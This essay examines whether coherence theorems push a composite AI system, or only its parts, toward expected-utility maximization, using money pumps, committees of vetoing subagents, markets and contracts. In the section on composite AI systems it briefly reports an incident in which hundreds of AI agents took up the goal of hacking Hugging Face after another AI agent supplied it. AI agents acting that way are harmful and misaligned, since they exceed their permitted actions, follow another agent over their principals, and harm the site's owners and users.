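# Whether coherence theorems constrain a whole AI system or only its parts

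## What coherence theorems say, and the single chooser they assume

Coherence theorems are results in decision theory, the mathematical study of choice. Each one ties a particular inconsistency in someone's beliefs or preferences to a particular penalty, according to Arbital's encyclopedia-style entry *Coherence theorems*. The term "coherent" goes back to the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, he reserved it in 1937 for degrees of belief that leave a bettor safe from a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each acceptable to the bettor but together lose money whatever happens.

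Later writers extended the idea from beliefs to preferences, and people worried about AI safety used it to forecast how AI systems will develop. In their usage, a coherent chooser acts as if maximizing the expected value of one fixed utility function, which gives every outcome a number. They argue that an incoherent chooser either loses things to anyone who spots the inconsistency or throws gains away. They predict that developers and competitors will weed out such systems, so capable systems will drift towards coherence.

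The argument is about a single chooser, but many of the things people apply it to have parts with different preferences. A company has a board, an organism has genes whose interests can diverge, and an AI product may consist of several models that vote on or bargain over each other's work. These are composite systems, meaning that each has several parts, or members, that an observer can describe as having their own preferences. If exploitation penalizes incoherence, it is not obvious whether this pushes the members, the whole system, or neither toward coherence.

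### Preferences and the expected-utility theorem

The theory starts with lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes, and preferences between them. Preferences are complete if they rank every pair of lotteries, either with one above the other or with both exactly equal. They are transitive if anyone who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, also ranks A at least as high as C. Independence applies to mixtures of lotteries. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee should also prefer a coin flip between tea and water to a coin flip between coffee and water, since the water is equally likely either way. A fourth axiom, continuity, rules out infinitely strong aversions. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer a gamble between A and C to B if A is likely enough, and must prefer B to the gamble if C is likely enough.

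John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a chooser who satisfies all four axioms has a utility function. In the version that Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives for a finite set of outcomes, there is a function u such that the chooser ranks lottery L at least as high as lottery M exactly when

Σ L(ω) · u(ω) ≥ Σ M(ω) · u(ω)

Here L(ω) is the probability that L yields the outcome ω. Each side is an expected utility, which is the sum, over all outcomes, of each outcome's utility times its probability.

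The utilities come from the chooser's own rankings. The worst outcome gets a utility of 0 and the best gets 1. The utility of any outcome in between is found from the gamble between best and worst that the chooser ranks equal to it. If that gamble has a 60 percent chance of the best outcome, the utility is 0.6, and the chooser will swap the sure outcome for a 70 percent gamble but not for a 50 percent one. The theorem supports only the claim that the chooser acts as if it had these utilities, which need not be stored anywhere in it. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, because multiplying every utility by a positive constant, or adding a constant to all of them, changes no choice. Different choosers' utilities therefore share no common scale, which makes it difficult to add up the utilities of several members.

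### A money pump, and a chooser who sees it coming

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the chooser, that leaves the chooser with a sure loss. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) opens with an example set in a dean's office in 1955. A candidate holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. Contract B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and contract C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. She prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case the more prestigious post pays only $500 less. But she prefers C to A, because the $1,000 difference matters more to her than the prestige. The dean charges her $20 to swap A for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. She then holds A again, has lost $60, and would accept the same trades again.

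A candidate who knows the dean's plan can stop the money pump by reasoning backwards. She sees that at the third offer she would pay to trade B for A. Accepting B at the second offer would therefore leave her with A, and she prefers C. So she buys C and refuses every later offer.

Gustafsson answers with a money pump that works on people with foresight. In the dean's case, she can pay $20 at once to keep A for good. If she declines, the dean will offer to swap A for B at no charge, and if she declines that too, he will offer to swap A for C, also at no charge. She knows she would take C at the last offer, so at the middle offer she is in effect choosing between B and C, and she would take B. She knows this too, so at the start she is choosing between B and A minus $20. She already showed that she would pay $20 to get from B to A, so she pays, even though she could have kept the same contract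 for free by declining all three offers.

The backward reasoning relies on the premise that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the chooser can still reach, not on options she has already given up. Gustafsson calls this premise decision-tree separability, and much of the later dispute is about it.

### Theorems and exploitation arguments

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is a representation theorem. It assumes that a chooser's preferences satisfy certain axioms and derives a utility function that represents them. It doesn't show that a chooser who violates an axiom can lose money as a result, which is what an exploitation argument is meant to show. Writers on AI have often conflated the two, and the terms are still used loosely. Levine, for example, introduces the von Neumann–Morgenstern result as a coherence theorem.

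The philosopher Elliott Thornley, posting as EJT, attacked this habit in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). He reviewed the results that AI safety writers cite and found none proving that a chooser that fails to maximize expected utility must follow a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse than some available alternative by the chooser's own standards and in no respect better. The representation theorems do not involve domination. Dutch book results do, but they constrain only beliefs, not preferences. The complete class theorem, a result from statistics, also involves domination, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences from the start. The remaining results are money-pump arguments, which are not theorems because they need substantive premises about how the chooser behaves.

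Thornley's main target is completeness. Suppose someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If she were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it, but it probably doesn't. She then has what he calls a preferential gap, and a chooser with such gaps has no expected-utility function. In the usual money pump against her, she willingly trades the egg for the album and then the album for a slightly damaged egg, which is plainly worse than the egg she started with.

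Her preferences don't compel her to swap at either step, though. Thornley proposes that she never choose an option strictly worse than one she turned down earlier. Having given up the intact egg, she would then refuse the damaged one. This rule protects her from every money pump that exploits incomplete preferences, and never makes her act against a preference, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which trades are coming and she can reason backwards. But it makes her choices depend on options that are no longer available, which separability forbids. Gustafsson thinks that this creates problems of its own. He is asking what rationality requires, however, while the forecast about AI concerns what systems will do, and it is hard to see why a system could not remember what it had turned down. This gap in the argument for completeness also affects Gustafsson's money pumps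 for the other axioms, because they assume complete preferences.

### Why the theorems may still bear on capable systems

One common reply is that money pumps are only an illustration. *A simple toy coherence theorem* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) makes this case with a small world that has no traders. The world moves from state to state in discrete steps, the system picks each move, and only the final state has value. Suppose the system can reach every state from every other but always stays where it is. If staying in state S is optimal when it could have gone anywhere else, S must be among the best states. The same is true of every other starting state, so all states must be equally good, and the behavior cannot be optimal for a system that prefers some final states to others. More generally, if a system steers to one final state from some starting points and to another from others, and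 could reach both each time, its behavior can be optimal only if the two states have equal value.

This answers the complaint that nobody goes around running money pumps on people, because ordinary options are enough to expose the inconsistency. It is a weaker reply to Thornley, because the proof gives each final state a single number from the start, and a person with preferential gaps will say that no such number exists. The proof also leaves out uncertainty, and it works only because value attaches to the final state alone. If value may also attach to the steps along the way, any behavior is optimal for some utility function, since one can write a function that rewards exactly what the system did. So before asking whether a system is coherent, one has to settle what its utility function ranges over. For a market, that might be total stocks of goods or who owns what, and the answer can depend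 on which one is chosen.

A more cautious reply gives up necessity and keeps a tendency. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) concludes that the arguments do not oblige advanced AI to be coherent but do suggest some pressure in that direction. Levine describes two sources of such pressure. Competition may over time favor agents without exploitable inconsistencies, and reinforcement learning, which trains a system by scoring its actions, writes a numerical objective into the process from the start. (Levine adds that a trained system often does not adopt the reward as its own goal.)

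The pressure probably doesn't go all the way to maximizing expected utility, because a chooser can avoid exploitation without doing so. The clearest case involves the continuity axiom. Someone might pay a penny to escape a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, and the same amount to escape a risk of 1 percent, or of one in a billion. Her preferences violate continuity, so no expected-utility function fits them. Yet she never suffers a sure loss, because each penny buys a real reduction in risk. Gustafsson, who defends all four axioms, admits that for continuity he has only something close to a money-pump argument.

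A money pump hurts a chooser only if somebody knows its preferences, wants to exploit them and can supply the goods. People who want to exploit an AI system will usually have easier methods, such as feeding it false information, which consistent preferences don't prevent. Consistency also takes resources. No real computer can calculate exact expected utility over a detailed picture of the world, and effort that goes into removing preference cycles could have gone into making the system better at its job. Company boards operate under fierce competition and still decide by majority vote, even though majority preferences can be cyclic. A reasonable guess is that selection removes inconsistencies where someone is likely to exploit them and leaves many others in place.

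### Weak and strong efficiency

The forecast combines two standards, and in practice a chooser can meet the weaker one without meeting the stronger. A chooser is weakly efficient if it never accepts a series of trades that ends in a sure loss. It is strongly efficient if it also never passes up a sure gain. Nate Soares's *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* is organized around this distinction. It reconstructs an argument between Soares and Wentworth, both AI safety researchers.

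Suppose a cook has plenty of peppers and mushrooms and always wants more of both. She knows she will get two offers, one to trade a mushroom for a pepper and the other to trade a pepper for two mushrooms. If she accepts both, she ends up with one more mushroom and the same number of peppers, whereas refusing both leaves her with what she started with.

Refusing both offers is weakly efficient, because she loses nothing and never will if she keeps refusing. But a coherent chooser in her position would not refuse both, because she could have gained an extra mushroom. A reluctance to swap peppers for mushrooms in either direction is enough to make her choices weakly efficient but not coherent.

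In the dialogue, Wentworth holds that competition gives an obvious reason to expect weak efficiency, because anything that can be drained of the valuable resources it controls will soon have none. He sees no equally strong reason to expect strong efficiency, and he thinks strong efficiency disappears once several agents combine into one system. Soares grants that ruling out money pumps is not enough to produce a utility function, but he denies that clever agents who value resources would pass up a sure gain just because they belong to a group. Whether he is right depends on what the group's members can do to secure that gain, which the theorems don't address because they assume a single chooser.

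### One chooser, three roles

In the dean's office, the candidate holds the circular preferences, makes the swaps, and bears the loss. The argument needs one party to do all three, because a loss puts pressure on preferences only if it reaches someone, or some selection process, that can change the choices those preferences produce. A single person fills all three roles so naturally that nobody lists this requirement among the premises.

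In a composite system, the preferences, choices and losses can belong to different parties. In *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*, Easwaran and Stern discuss at length an example from the philosopher David Christensen. A husband thinks there is a 25 percent chance of rain, and his wife thinks there is a 50 percent chance. A bookie makes a bet with the husband, who will win $1 if it stays dry and lose $3 if it rains. The bookie makes another with the wife, who will win $2 if it rains and lose $2 if it stays dry. Each bet is fair by that spouse's own estimate, but together the couple loses $1 whether it rains (−$3 + $2) or stays dry (+$1 − $2). Neither spouse has made a mistake, and each is coherent. They have separate preferences and make separate choices, but the loss comes out of their joint bank account.

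Christensen thought it obvious that spouses need not agree about the weather, and concluded that a sure loss across several sets of beliefs proves little. Others have replied that a couple who share an account and can talk to each other would be foolish to keep making bets that together guarantee a loss. Easwaran and Stern are closer to the second view. They hold that coherence arguments apply to a collection when its members share something they value and can coordinate their actions around it. If two legislators from the same party make separate stock market gambles that are bound to cost the party a point in the polls, they should have conferred. Legislators from opposing parties have no such reason to confer, since one of them may welcome the loss. A donor is also not at fault for failing to coordinate with the candidate he supports if the law bars him from doing so.

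Easwaran and Stern apply the same test within a single life. A person is a series of selves at different times, who usually, but not always, share aims and pass information along through memory. Saul before his conversion on the road to Damascus and Saul after it had little reason to keep their plans consistent with each other. So even the single chooser in the theorems is somewhat idealized, and a composite may be closer to that ideal than a person is, or further from it. But Easwaran and Stern are writing about what rationality demands. Selection could still bankrupt a firm whose members share no goal, and whether that makes the surviving firms coherent is a separate question from whether the members were irrational.

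AI systems can be composite in several ways. A single neural network might contain subagents, internal parts with different goals, though whether trained networks do is an open empirical question. In a voting ensemble, several models answer the same question and the system returns the majority's answer. In a team of agents, models with different jobs work on one task and hand results to each other. In a market of AIs, agents that work for different owners buy, sell and negotiate. The three roles separate easily in such arrangements, as when one model sets the goal, another acts, and the customer pays. Levine cites an extreme case, the July 2026 hacking of the AI platform Hugging Face, in which hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of breaking into the site after another AI agent, not a human, supplied it.

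There are four main answers to what exploitation pressure does to a system of this kind.

- Only the members become coherent. Wentworth originally argued this about markets. Nobody can pump money out of a market of utility-maximizing traders, but the market has no utility function over goods, because the trades it accepts depend on which trader currently owns what.
- The whole becomes coherent. This is Soares's position in the dialogue, and it later persuaded Wentworth. In Wentworth and Lorell's *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), members who can each veto a change stand to gain by signing contracts beforehand, and the contracts fill the gaps in the group's preferences until it acts as a single maximizer.
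- The whole becomes orderly without becoming an expected-utility maximizer. Its members strike deals that waste nothing, so that no available alternative would be better for one of them and worse for none, and yet no single fixed utility function fits what the group does.
- The whole stays exploitable, however coherent its members are. Christensen's couple is a mild case. The philosopher Rabinowicz set out to show that a bookie could do the same to people who share both their goals and their starting beliefs, as long as they receive different information and have to decide independently.

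## The case that only the parts become coherent

Wentworth came to this question from finance. In AXRP's podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), he recalled that outsiders can pump hardly any money out of an efficient financial market, and that the coherence theorems, as he read them, imply that such a system maximizes expected utility. He looked for the market's utility function, but found that economists already had a term for its absence, the nonexistence of a representative agent. A representative agent is a single imagined utility maximizer whose choices match those of the whole group.

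In *Why Subagents?* (2019), Wentworth proposed a change to the theorems. Selection tends to remove systems that waste resources, but a system can let its history affect its choices without wasting any. Wentworth argued that such a system behaves like a committee of utility maximizers in which every member has a veto. Each member then has a utility function, but the system as a whole does not.

### A committee that orders pizza

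Two people order a pizza under a unanimity rule, so they change their current order only if neither objects. One wants pepperoni and doesn't care about mushrooms, and the other wants mushrooms and doesn't care about pepperoni. Starting from a plain cheese pizza, they will add either topping, since one of them gains and the other loses nothing, and they will then add the second topping for the same reason. But they will never swap one topping for the other, because the person who would lose their preferred topping vetoes the swap.

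Nobody can take money from this committee by charging it for a series of trades that returns it to where it started. Every change it accepts makes someone better off and nobody worse off, so no series of changes can end where it began. Yet no utility function over pizzas fits its behavior. If the function ranked either pepperoni or mushroom higher, the committee would accept a swap to that pizza, but it refuses both swaps. If the function ranked them equally, a slightly better crust would be enough to make the committee switch, and it isn't. Thornley found the same kind of gap between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album.

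The pizza the committee ends up with therefore depends on the order of the offers. It ends up with pepperoni if the waiter offers pepperoni first and mushroom as a replacement, and with mushroom if he reverses the offers. One could number the four pizzas so that the committee never moves to a lower number, and Wentworth calls such a numbering a weak utility function. But the numbers would have to rank one topping above the other, which would suggest an undiscovered preference between them, when in fact the committee has a settled disposition to keep whichever topping it has.

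### Order dimension

The pizza committee is an instance of a general result. If an agent's preferences over a finite number of options contain no cycles, some committee of utility maximizers under a unanimity rule will make exactly the same choices as the agent.

If the system's preferences have no cycles, we can always list the options so that each one comes after everything it beats. If the system has a gap between A and B, some of these lists put A first and others put B first. We then form a committee with one member for each such list, who prefers options that come later in it. When the system prefers B to A, every member agrees, so the committee switches from A to B. When the system has a gap between them, at least one member objects to switching in each direction, so the committee keeps the option it has.

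This recipe usually gives the committee more members than necessary. The order dimension of a set of preferences is the smallest number of members that can reproduce them. The pizza preferences have order dimension two. If plain is plotted at (0, 0), pepperoni at (1, 0), mushroom at (0, 1) and a pizza with both toppings at (1, 1), the committee moves from one pizza to another only if neither coordinate falls and at least one rises. If preferences rank every pair of options, their order dimension is one and the committee is a single utility maximizer.

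The committee may need many members. Suppose ten vineyards each produce a table wine and a vintage. A collector who owns one bottle will trade any table wine for a vintage from a different vineyard, but she can't rank the two wines from the same vineyard. For each vineyard, some committee member must rank the table wine above the vintage, or the committee would make that trade. No member can do this for two vineyards, because her preferences would be circular. That member would have to rank the first table wine above the first vintage, the first vintage at least as high as the second table wine, the second table wine above the second vintage, and the second vintage at least as high as the first table wine. The collector's preferences over twenty bottles therefore require ten members.

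Economists have long studied representations of this kind. As *Coordinate-free utility theory* (2025) sets out, the general form is a family of utility functions 𝒰 such that

x is at least as good as y exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y) for every u in 𝒰.

Wentworth's argument covers only choices without risk, and he left the version with uncertainty as a wide-open conjecture. Aumann, and later Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, had already given part of an answer by showing that sets of expected-utility functions can represent incomplete preferences over lotteries. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) finds that this approach works in general when the set of outcomes is finite or countably infinite, but can fail when the set is larger. These theorems assume axioms such as independence. Wentworth's conjecture needs a further argument, because it starts only from the fact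 that nobody can exploit the system and concludes that the system will fit such a committee, even if the system's preferences depend on its path and the committee's members hold different beliefs.

### Path dependence and hidden state

Many gaps come from a system's history. Wentworth imagines a traveler who prefers New York to Boston if she has just come from Washington, but Boston to New York if she has just come from Philadelphia. These preferences contradict each other unless her route counts as part of her situation, which makes "New York, from Washington" and "New York, from Philadelphia" separate states that look alike from outside. The route is a hidden state, a fact inside the system that affects its choices but does not appear in the options offered to it.

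No trip can take her from one of these New Yorks to the other, so she never has to choose between them. Wentworth treats this as a missing preference. But the traveler example alone is a weak argument for modeling an agent as a committee. Since she never faces that choice, one utility function over the longer list of states can fit everything she does.

A market is a better case, because people could propose the missing moves and traders would refuse them. Its hidden state is the distribution of wealth. Someone could ask Alice to give Bob ten peppers for nothing, or ask Bob to do the same for Alice. Each would decline, so the distribution would not change either way. Each trader effectively has a veto, because they control their own goods and care only about those. When an outsider offers the market a trade, it goes through if the traders can divide what they give up and what they receive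 so that none of them is worse off.

This explains why nobody can pump goods out of such a market. Suppose the traders have dealt with one another until no reshuffling of their goods would help one without hurting another, and an outsider then makes a series of trades that leaves the market with less of something and no more of anything else. Every trader accepted every step, so none is worse off than before. But then the traders could have reached the same final holdings on their own and given the leftover goods to one of them, making that trader better off without hurting the others. This contradicts the assumption that no such reshuffling remained.

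It also suggests why the pressure to become coherent might fall on the members. A trader with circular preferences has no such protection, since an outsider can trade with her alone and nobody else has a reason to object. She loses her wealth and therefore her influence on prices.

If hidden states can be added freely, even a wasteful system can fit a committee. The candidate in the dean's office pays $20 for each swap and ends up with the contract she started with. If "contract A on the first visit" and "contract A on the second visit" count as different states, her preferences no longer contain a cycle, and some committee fits them, even though she has lost $60. So while a system that wastes nothing can always be modeled as a committee, fitting a committee rules out waste only if we have settled beforehand which things count as resources.

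### When a group has a representative agent

In the podcast, Wentworth described a market whose traders together hold 100 shares of Apple and 100 of Google, and later hold 150 of each. Depending on the trades they made in between, they might then be willing to exchange the shares one for one, or they might want two for one. If trading has enriched the people who like Apple, its price will be higher relative to Google's. He gave no numerical example because, he said, the calculation is messy.

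Economists have worked out when this kind of thing cannot happen. Chiappori and Ekeland (2011), in *New Developments in Aggregation Economics*, trace the basic answer to Antonelli in 1886, though the usual name for it is Gorman's condition, after his work of 1953. Let Dᵢ(p, yᵢ) be the goods that person i buys at prices p with income yᵢ. Gorman asked when a single demand function D exists such that

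D(p, Σ yᵢ) = Σ Dᵢ(p, yᵢ)

for every way of dividing the total income. Moving a dollar from one person to another leaves the left side unchanged, so the person who receives it must buy exactly what the other person stops buying. Since this has to be true of rich and poor alike, each person's purchases must rise in a straight line with income, and the slopes must be the same for everyone:

Dᵢ(p, yᵢ) = aᵢ(p) + b(p) · yᵢ

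People can differ in aᵢ, the part of their demand that does not depend on income, but they must all spend an extra dollar the same way. Chiappori and Ekeland report that household spending data provide strong evidence that they do not.

A group can still have a representative agent under other special conditions. For example, it can have one if everyone divides their spending among goods in the same proportions as they get richer, and each person always receives a fixed share of total income. This condition works by keeping the distribution of wealth from changing.

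Even then, the representative agent may be a poor guide to the preferences of the people it stands for. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, describes Jerison's example of two consumers. The representative agent makes the same choices as the two combined, yet it prefers a situation that both consumers consider worse than the alternative.

Jackson and Yariv (2018), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, study a more demanding kind of representative, whose utility from the average allocation must equal a weighted average of the members' utilities and whose utility function must come from the same family as theirs. They prove that this is possible only if utility is linear in goods x, V(x; a) = c · x + h(a), where a stands for personal characteristics such as patience or attitude to risk. Economists ordinarily use nonlinear utility functions,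 because an extra dollar means more to a poor person than to a rich one.

These results don't quite prove Wentworth's claim. Gorman's condition has to hold for every division of income, including divisions that a particular market would never reach. Jackson and Yariv rule out a representative who resembles the members, but a market might maximize a function of some other shape. The results do suggest that a utility function over totals arises only rarely and by chance, which is most of what Wentworth needs to show.

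### How little individual rationality implies

In the 1970s, Sonnenschein, Mantel and Debreu proved related results about excess demand, the difference between what people want to hold at given prices and what they already own. For a single well-behaved consumer, utility maximization tightly limits how excess demand responds to prices. The three economists asked how far these limits still apply to the combined excess demand of many consumers.

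Kirman lists three properties that survive when individual demands are added together. Total excess demand changes continuously with prices. Its total value at those prices is zero, since people pay for what they buy with what they sell. And it depends only on relative prices, so doubling every price changes nothing. Debreu proved that no other properties survive. For any function of prices with these three properties, there is a group of consumers, each with textbook preferences and some initial goods, whose total excess demand equals that function at all prices above a minimum, which can be as small as one likes. The group needs only as many people as there are goods. Mantel showed that the result holds even if every consumer's spending shares stay fixed as income changes.

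A market may choose bundle x over y on one occasion and y over x on another, even if every trader in it is coherent. A single utility maximizer with a strict preference between the two bundles would never do that. But an outsider can't use this apparent inconsistency to money-pump the market, because each trader still refuses any trade that leaves them worse off.

### Alice, Bob and the price of mushrooms

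The dialogue between Soares and Wentworth includes a small market in which Alice and Bob trade peppers and mushrooms. Alice cares more about peppers and Bob more about mushrooms. With p peppers and m mushrooms, Alice's utility is log p + 0.5 log m, and Bob's is 0.5 log p + log m, using base-10 logarithms.

If the market price is 3 peppers per mushroom, Alice stops trading when one more mushroom is worth the same to her as three more peppers. An extra mushroom adds utility in proportion to 0.5/m and an extra pepper in proportion to 1/p, so she stops when 0.5/m = 3/p, where she holds 6 peppers for every mushroom. The same calculation for Bob gives 1/m = 1.5/p, or 1.5 peppers for every mushroom. (The dialogue as published gives each of them the other's ratio, so its figures are wrong.) The price fixes only these ratios, so an observer who knows the price can't tell which of the two is rich.

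An outsider now offers 60,000 peppers for 10,000 mushrooms, all or nothing.

| Who owns nearly everything | Holdings before | Holdings after | Gain from peppers | Loss from mushrooms | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 120,000 peppers, 20,000 mushrooms | 180,000 peppers, 10,000 mushrooms | 0.176 | 0.151 | Accept |
| Bob | 30,000 peppers, 20,000 mushrooms | 90,000 peppers, 10,000 mushrooms | 0.239 | 0.301 | Refuse |

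The same offer at the same price leads to opposite answers. Bob would still refuse if he had exactly what Alice had, so the different numbers of peppers in the two markets can't explain the disagreement. With 120,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms, he would gain 0.088 from the extra peppers and lose 0.301 from the missing mushrooms. No utility function over total goods can rank the same change from the same totals as both an improvement and a loss.

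The market also fails Gorman's condition. Alice spends two thirds of her wealth on peppers and Bob one third, so moving a dollar from her to him shifts 33 cents of demand from peppers to mushrooms.

Soares points out that the example relies on unequal wealth from the start. He had heard of cases in which wealth becomes unequal only through trading, but had not constructed one himself. This could happen if a stranger offers a bargain to either Alice or Bob, making whoever receives it richer. The totals can be the same in either case, while the market's later choices differ.

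### Preferences over who gets what

Wentworth concludes from the example that groups of agents do not in general act like an agent. Soares objects that Wentworth has chosen the wrong set of outcomes. He says nobody claimed that people with preferences over goods must combine into an agent with preferences over the total amounts of those goods. The natural guess, in his view, is that the market has preferences over allocations, meaning complete lists of who owns what. "Alice gains 60,000 peppers and loses 10,000 mushrooms" and "Bob gains 60,000 peppers and loses 10,000 mushrooms" are then different outcomes, so a market can consistently accept one and refuse the other, even though both change the totals by the same amount.

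This answers the charge of inconsistency, and later work in economics supports it. Chiappori and Ekeland describe how Brown and Matzkin showed in 1996 that the theory of market equilibrium has testable consequences, which many economists had for years taken Debreu's theorem to rule out. Brown and Matzkin looked at how equilibrium prices change with what each person initially owns. The theory restricts the data if an observer knows these individual endowments, but not if the observer knows only their total. So the order that seems to disappear in the aggregate can still be detected by anyone who knows how the goods are distributed.

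The market's preferences remain incomplete even when they are defined over allocations, which specify who owns what. They still have an order dimension above one, so no single utility function can represent them. Wentworth responds in the dialogue with an example of two offers. In one, Alice loses 1 pepper and Bob gains 2 mushrooms. In the other, Alice gains 3 peppers and Bob loses 2 mushrooms. Alice vetoes the first and Bob vetoes the second, although accepting both would have given Alice 2 more peppers and left Bob with what he started with. The market has passed up a sure gain, so it is weakly but not strongly efficient.

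Alice and Bob could close such gaps by making a deal in advance. Whether they would do so became the main disagreement between Soares and Wentworth. If Alice and Bob can't or don't make a deal, Wentworth's original conclusion holds for this market, even with Soares's choice of outcomes.

### Whether the members are really there

The members of a market are known from the start, but Wentworth also wanted to apply the argument to systems whose parts are unknown, especially people. He suggested that human behavior approximates the choices of a committee of utility maximizers. If an AI could read a person's values from a complete brain scan, he would bet that it would find several optimizers negotiating with each other rather than one.

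The representation result gives little support to that bet. It shows that an imaginary committee would make the same choices as the system, but many different committees would do so. For example, the two people ordering pizza could be replaced by two who like both toppings but disagree about whether pepperoni or mushroom is better. The new pair would accept and refuse exactly the same offers, so watching the orders could not show which pair was ordering. Likewise, nobody would conclude from the result that the wine collector has ten agents in her head.

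Preferences can also have gaps for reasons that don't involve members. A chooser may lack information about two options or may not have had time to compare them. A program can avoid exploitation without internal negotiation by following Thornley's rule about options it has turned down.

Some readers of *Why Subagents?* doubted that every subagent has a veto. One commented that in a mind, a majority or plurality of subagents might decide what gets attention. Another replied that a few subagents may be strong enough to block a particular decision, and that the process looks unanimous if one ignores the weaker ones. That is plausible, but it makes the committee model harder to test, because one can decide after the fact which subagents were strong enough to count.

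Wentworth has conjectured that subagent-like behavior evolves mainly in organisms that really consist of subagents. In such an organism, most mutations will produce a different set of subagents, which will still avoid wasteful cycles. In an organism built some other way, most mutations will disrupt whatever balance kept it from wasting resources. This is a claim about which designs evolution can easily reach, and testing it requires looking inside bacteria, brains or trained networks, because either kind of design could produce the same choices.

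Even when we know what the members of a group are, orderly behavior in the group does not guarantee that its members are orderly. Kirman stresses that a group can show a certain rationality although the individuals in it do not. Chiappori and Ekeland give a related example from Hildenbrand, in which total demand for goods moves in the opposite direction to prices, as textbooks predict, although each individual's demand need not. This pattern arises because income is distributed so that there are fewer people at each higher level.

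The claim that the parts become coherent thus depends on selection acting on them, as it does when a trader with circular preferences loses her money. The parts often have parts of their own. Wentworth says in the dialogue that the participants in a market are probably better described as small markets than as agents. An investment firm is a single trader on the stock exchange, but its partners have different aims and can block each other's proposals, so his argument against a utility function for the exchange also applies to the firm.

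## The case that the whole becomes coherent

Together, the two offers that Alice and Bob's market refuses would add 2 peppers to its stock and leave its number of mushrooms unchanged. Alice would receive both peppers, but she could give one to Bob, and each would then have one more pepper than before.

Soares holds that capable people would naturally find this deal, because they want the peppers. Wentworth replies that the deal needs a side payment outside the market, at a different price from the market's. Soares agrees, and says the members would fight to set up a channel for such payments.

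In his view they could even do without one. Suppose Alice and Bob both know that the next offer is equally likely to give Alice $1,000,000 and cost Bob $1, or to give Bob $1,000,000 and cost Alice $1. They can't pay each other. If each waits to see the offer and vetoes any loss, neither gets anything. If they agree beforehand to accept whichever offer comes, each expects to gain $499,999.50.

Soares makes this claim only about capable members. He grants that many existing systems are even worse at taking sure gains than at avoiding money pumps, and he agrees with Wentworth that the pancreas and the thalamus will not start trading energy on the side. Wentworth wanted a theory that would also describe bacteria, financial markets and people. So the two could agree about what clever bargainers would do but disagree about how many real systems contain them.

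### A contract between two diners

Wentworth came to accept Soares's point about bargaining, and *Why Not Subagents?* turns it into a general argument, which Wentworth and Lorell present as an intuitive sketch and not a rigorous proof. Two diners, David and John, share one pizza and have these utilities:

| Diner | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
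| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

From time to time someone offers John and David a random pizza in exchange for the one they have, and they accept only if both prefer the new one. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but David likes anchovy more than either, and John likes it less than either. So they never trade anchovy for mushroom or pepperoni, or either of those for anchovy.

Wentworth and Lorell call this pattern strong incompleteness. A system is strongly incomplete if it prefers one option to another and has no preference between a third option and either of them. No utility function fits such a system. If "no preference" meant equal utility, mushroom and pepperoni would each have the same utility as anchovy, and so the same utility as each other, but the group prefers pepperoni to mushroom.

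The diners can do better by signing a contract before any offers arrive. John promises not to veto a change from mushroom to anchovy, which leaves him 1 worse off and David 2 better off. In return, David promises not to veto a change from anchovy to pepperoni, which leaves him 1 worse off and John 2 better off. The group now has a complete ranking, with sausage at the top, followed by pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

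Suppose they will start with mushroom or anchovy, at even odds, and will then get one offer, of pepperoni or anchovy, again at even odds. If both keep their vetoes, the only swap they make is from mushroom to pepperoni. They end up with mushroom a quarter of the time, pepperoni a quarter of the time and anchovy half the time. Under the contract they also swap mushroom for anchovy and anchovy for pepperoni, so they end up with pepperoni half the time and anchovy the other half.

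The chance of anchovy is the same in both cases, because the two new swaps are equally likely and cancel out. The only net change is that pepperoni replaces mushroom a quarter of the time, which raises each diner's utility by 1 when it happens. Each diner's expected utility therefore rises by 0.25, David's from 2.25 to 2.5 and John's from 1.75 to 2.

### When one promise costs more than the other

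Suppose the diners start with mushroom a quarter of the time and with anchovy the other three quarters. David would have to give up anchovy three times as often as John would have to accept it. The full contract would lower David's expected utility from 2.625 to 2.5, so he would refuse to sign.

Wentworth and Lorell's remedy is to make a promise binding only with some probability, using a random draw as soon as the diners sign to settle whether it binds. Suppose John's promise always binds and David's binds with probability q. The group then swaps mushroom for anchovy with probability 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8, and anchovy for pepperoni with probability 3/4 × 1/2 × q. If q = 1/3, these probabilities are equal, so the chance of ending up with anchovy doesn't change. The contract then moves a probability of 1/8 from mushroom to pepperoni, and each diner gains 0.125.

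The same method works for any strongly incomplete trio. The group adds a preference for C over A with probability p, and a preference for B over C with probability q. Raising p makes C more common, and raising q makes it less common. If setting both probabilities to 1 makes C more common than it was without a contract, the group lowers p until C is as common as before. If it makes C less common, the group lowers q instead. The contract then only shifts probability from A to B, which every member welcomes.

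This works only if both kinds of swap have some chance of coming up, so the diners must sign before they know what they will start with. If they already have mushroom and expect one more offer, only John's promise can matter, and he loses 0.5 on average by making it, so he refuses to sign. If they already have anchovy, the same is true of David. In the original story they start with cheese, which both will gladly exchange for the first topping offered, so an early contract can cover both possibilities.

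### From contracts to a single ranking

A group with strongly incomplete preferences can thus find a contract that makes every member better off. If its members can sign any contract, they will keep signing until no strong incompleteness is left. Wentworth and Lorell then need to show that the resulting group acts on a single ranking.

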